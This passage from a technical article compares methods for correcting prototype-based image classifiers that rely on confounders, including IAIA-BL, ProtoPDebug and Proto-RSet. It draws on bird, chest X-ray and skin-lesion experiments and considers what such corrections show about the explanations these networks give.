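Another approach is to control where prototypes respond during training. Barnett and colleagues did this in 2021 with IAIA-BL, a prototype network for classifying masses in mammograms. Radiologists mark the relevant pixels in some of the training images, and an additional cost penalises prototypes for responding elsewhere. Bontempelli and colleagues give the cost as

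$$\ell = \frac{\lambda}{|D|}\sum_{(x,m,y)\in D}\Big(\sum_{p\in P_y}\lVert(1-m)\odot a(p,x)\rVert+\sum_{p\notin P_y}\lVert a(p,x)\rVert\Big)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for pixels marked as relevant and 0 for the rest, and $a(p,x)$ is the enlarged activation map of prototype $p$ on image $x$. The first inner sum penalises prototypes of the correct class for high activation outside the relevant pixels, and the second penalises prototypes of other classes for high activation anywhere.

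Activation precision measures success as the share of highlighted pixels that fall inside the marked area. If 2,000 of a map's 2,500 highlighted pixels lie on the marked mass, its precision is 0.8.

The loss term and activation precision both rely on the enlarged map, which can highlight the wrong part of the image. A latent patch over the mass can still depend on a label at the edge of the X-ray, so training could move the highlight onto the mass while the label continued to affect the score. High activation precision therefore shows that the explanation highlights the right place, but the network may still be using other parts of the image.

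Marking pixels is also expensive, because an outline drawn on one mammogram does not apply to the next.

### Marking prototypes to forget

ProtoPDebug asks for less work. It shows the user each prototype with the training images that match it best. If the highlighted area is a confounder, the user marks it, and the program encodes that area and adds it to a list of forbidden vectors. The program then trains the network further with a forgetting cost:

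$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\ \max_{p\in P_y,\ f\in F_y}\ \text{act}(p,f)$$

where $v$ is the number of classes, $F_y$ is the list of forbidden vectors for class $y$, and $\text{act}(p,f)$ is ProtoPNet's similarity score between a prototype and a forbidden vector. A prototype at a squared distance of 0.02 from a forbidden vector adds about 3.9 to the sum for its class. Moving it to a squared distance of 1 reduces this to about 0.7. A second, optional cost keeps prototypes close to areas that the user has approved. Because the forbidden list stays in force, the cost also discourages the network from learning the same confounder again.

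Bontempelli and colleagues first compared ProtoPDebug and IAIA-BL on photographs of five bird species. For three of the species, the training photographs contained coloured squares that were absent from the test photographs. Given one marked example of each square, ProtoPDebug matched a ProtoPNet trained on photographs without squares. IAIA-BL did not, even with the relevant pixels marked in every training image. However, ProtoPDebug sometimes relied on water instead of the squares, and no one had marked water as something to avoid.

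They then tested natural backgrounds, making corrections for the five species whose recognition suffered most from training with the background included. In each round, ten people with no special training judged whether the highlighted areas covered part of a bird or only background. They took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. At least eight of the ten judged that 19 of 97 areas showed only background in the first round, 6 of 74 in the second and 3 of 78 in the third.

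The table shows the results for each species. Activation precision here gives more weight to strongly highlighted pixels, and each figure is the average for the species' two prototypes.

| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
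| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The average gain in F1 is large, but the researchers had chosen species for which the background was especially harmful. The seaside sparrow is an exception, because the network hardly got better at recognising it even though the highlights moved onto the bird.

The corrections also revealed new confounders. After the first round of feedback, the network began to use the sea to identify one species. In an earlier run, a prototype moved from tree branches to a chain. Forbidding one background feature can therefore lead the network to use another that fits the training photographs.

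Bontempelli and colleagues turned off projection because it tended to pull prototypes towards the confounders, so the corrected networks also lacked ProtoPNet's guarantee that each prototype's picture is exact rather than approximate. The team also froze the main layers of the encoder, so those layers recorded the background just as before, and only the later layers and the prototypes could learn to ignore it.

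### Choosing among equally accurate networks

In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) avoid retraining the encoder. A Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform about equally well on a task. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps a trained ProtoPNet's encoder and prototypes fixed and varies only the last layer's weights. Each prototype can count only towards its own class.

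Finding the best weights $w^*$ is a convex problem, and near $w^*$ a quadratic formula approximates how much the training loss rises when the weights change. The set contains every $w$ for which

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)\ \le\ \theta-\ell(w^*)$$

Here $\ell(w^*)$ is the lowest loss, $\theta$ is the highest acceptable loss, usually 10% above the lowest, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. To remove a prototype, the program searches the set for a point where that prototype's weight is zero. If there is none, it reports that the prototype can't be removed while keeping the loss acceptable.

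When one prototype is removed, another can take over its role. Suppose two prototypes each have a best weight of 1, both diagonal entries of $H$ are 1, and both off-diagonal entries are 0.9 because the two scores usually rise and fall together. Setting the first weight to zero without changing the second raises the loss by 0.5. If the second weight increases to 1.9, the loss rises by only 0.095. With an allowance of 0.1, the first prototype can therefore be removed only if the second's weight almost doubles. Donnelly and colleagues show a real case in which removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. If the two scores rise together because both prototypes respond to water, the model still relies on water after the first prototype and its picture are removed.

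Experiments with Proto-RSet used three datasets and six backbones, and removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and each removal took at most a few seconds. Deleting the prototypes and reoptimising the remaining weights also preserved accuracy, so Proto-RSet's main advantages are its speed and its warnings.

In a user study, the researchers added a coloured square to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species. The validation photographs had no squares. Participants had to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Fifty-one people completed the task, but the researchers excluded 20 who had found too few such prototypes or had removed unrelated ones. The table shows what happened when each method removed the prototypes chosen by the remaining 31 participants.

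| Method | Average computing time | Average change in accuracy | Standard deviation of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only | almost none | −6.4 points | 2.9 |
| Delete and retrain the last layer with a penalty | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points | 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points | 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points | 0.7 |

Proto-RSet was much faster and more predictable than ProtoPDebug. Given one participant's choices, Proto-RSet left seven prototypes that still focused on squares, and ProtoPDebug left 21. The participant had missed all seven of those left by Proto-RSet.

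The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that the correction succeeded. Participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average, though the researchers had found only 27 that clearly focused on squares. Deletion alone lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, which suggests that many of the other prototypes helped to recognise birds, or that removing more prototypes from some species than from others upset the balance between them. Proto-RSet recovered most of that loss, but it did not make the network better at recognising birds without squares. The encoder had learned from photographs with squares, and changing the last layer could not improve what it had learned about the birds.

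### Corrections in medical networks

Confounders are a particular concern in medicine because an image can show which hospital or machine produced it. Elhadri and colleagues report that prototype networks often learn many irrelevant prototypes and fail to capture the relevant region of medical images.

Bontempelli and colleagues applied ProtoPDebug to chest X-rays from people with and without COVID-19. The training set had 250 positive and 7,390 negative images, and the test images came from other collections. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and marked only obvious confounders, such as areas outside the body. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over the correction rounds.

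That is a large improvement, but from a very low start. If the figures are averages over the two classes, as in the experiment with coloured squares, a network that labelled every test image positive would score about 0.26, and one that labelled them all negative about 0.40. The original network predicted COVID-19 far too often. The corrected network did better than always giving either answer, but was still far from good enough for diagnosis. The loss term for keeping approved areas made a considerable difference, since F1 in the last round was only 0.40 without it.

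PIP-Net allows a more direct correction. Some of the fracture prototypes shown by Elhadri and colleagues match categories in the Weber classification, which doctors use for ankle fractures. Researchers who trained PIP-Net to detect fractures and skin cancer found that its prototypes also exposed problems, such as unwanted text in X-rays, and that people could disable those prototypes by hand. However, disabling a text prototype does not change the encoder, so the text could still affect other scores.

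Donnelly and colleagues tried Proto-RSet on a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. They judged that ten of the network's 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine of these, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet gave a warning against removing the tenth, which also seemed to be a confounder. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

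They present the warning as protection against an unreasonable request. The warning does show that the network depended heavily on the prototype, but accuracy on photographs from the same collection cannot show whether that dependence is medically sound. The prototype might capture useful information about the surrounding skin, or its highlight might be in the wrong place. It might also respond to a confounder that appears in the test photographs, and a doctor would then be right to remove the prototype despite the lower accuracy.

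Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, concludes that ProtoPNet's explanations of breast masses agree with a radiologist's view. The evaluation covered the quality of the prototypes, the clinical validity of the matches and the overall relevance of the explanations. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible to an expert, but a radiologist looking at a highlighted mass cannot see whether something else in the image raised the score.

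### What a correction is evidence for

A correction can test an explanation because, if the explanation is accurate, we can predict the correction's effect. If a network relies on branches to identify a bird, making it forget branches should improve its answers for photographs with different backgrounds. The higher F1 scores with ProtoPDebug therefore support the explanations that users acted on, and are better evidence than a user's opinion that a match looks sensible.

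The evidence would be stronger with a control in which the network forgot the same number of randomly chosen patches. If F1 rose just as much, the improvement would have come from the extra training and not from the users' choices. Unchanged accuracy is much weaker evidence, because Donnelly and colleagues removed 100 random prototypes without lowering accuracy. A network that performs as well as before may therefore have lost the wrong prototypes.

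An explanation can be true even if a correction based on it fails. If retraining brings water back through another prototype, for example, the old explanation may still have described the old network correctly. The failure might also come from the user's feedback. Elhadri and colleagues note that human feedback requires prototypes with a clear meaning, and a user cannot sensibly keep or reject one that mixes a beak with a branch.

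The case against the explanation is stronger if researchers remove every prototype that shows the confounder, leave the encoder unchanged, and find that the confounder still affects the answer. The remaining prototypes must then be responding to something their pictures do not show. Researchers could check this in the bird study by pasting an orange square onto an ordinary photograph and recording which of the remaining similarity scores change.
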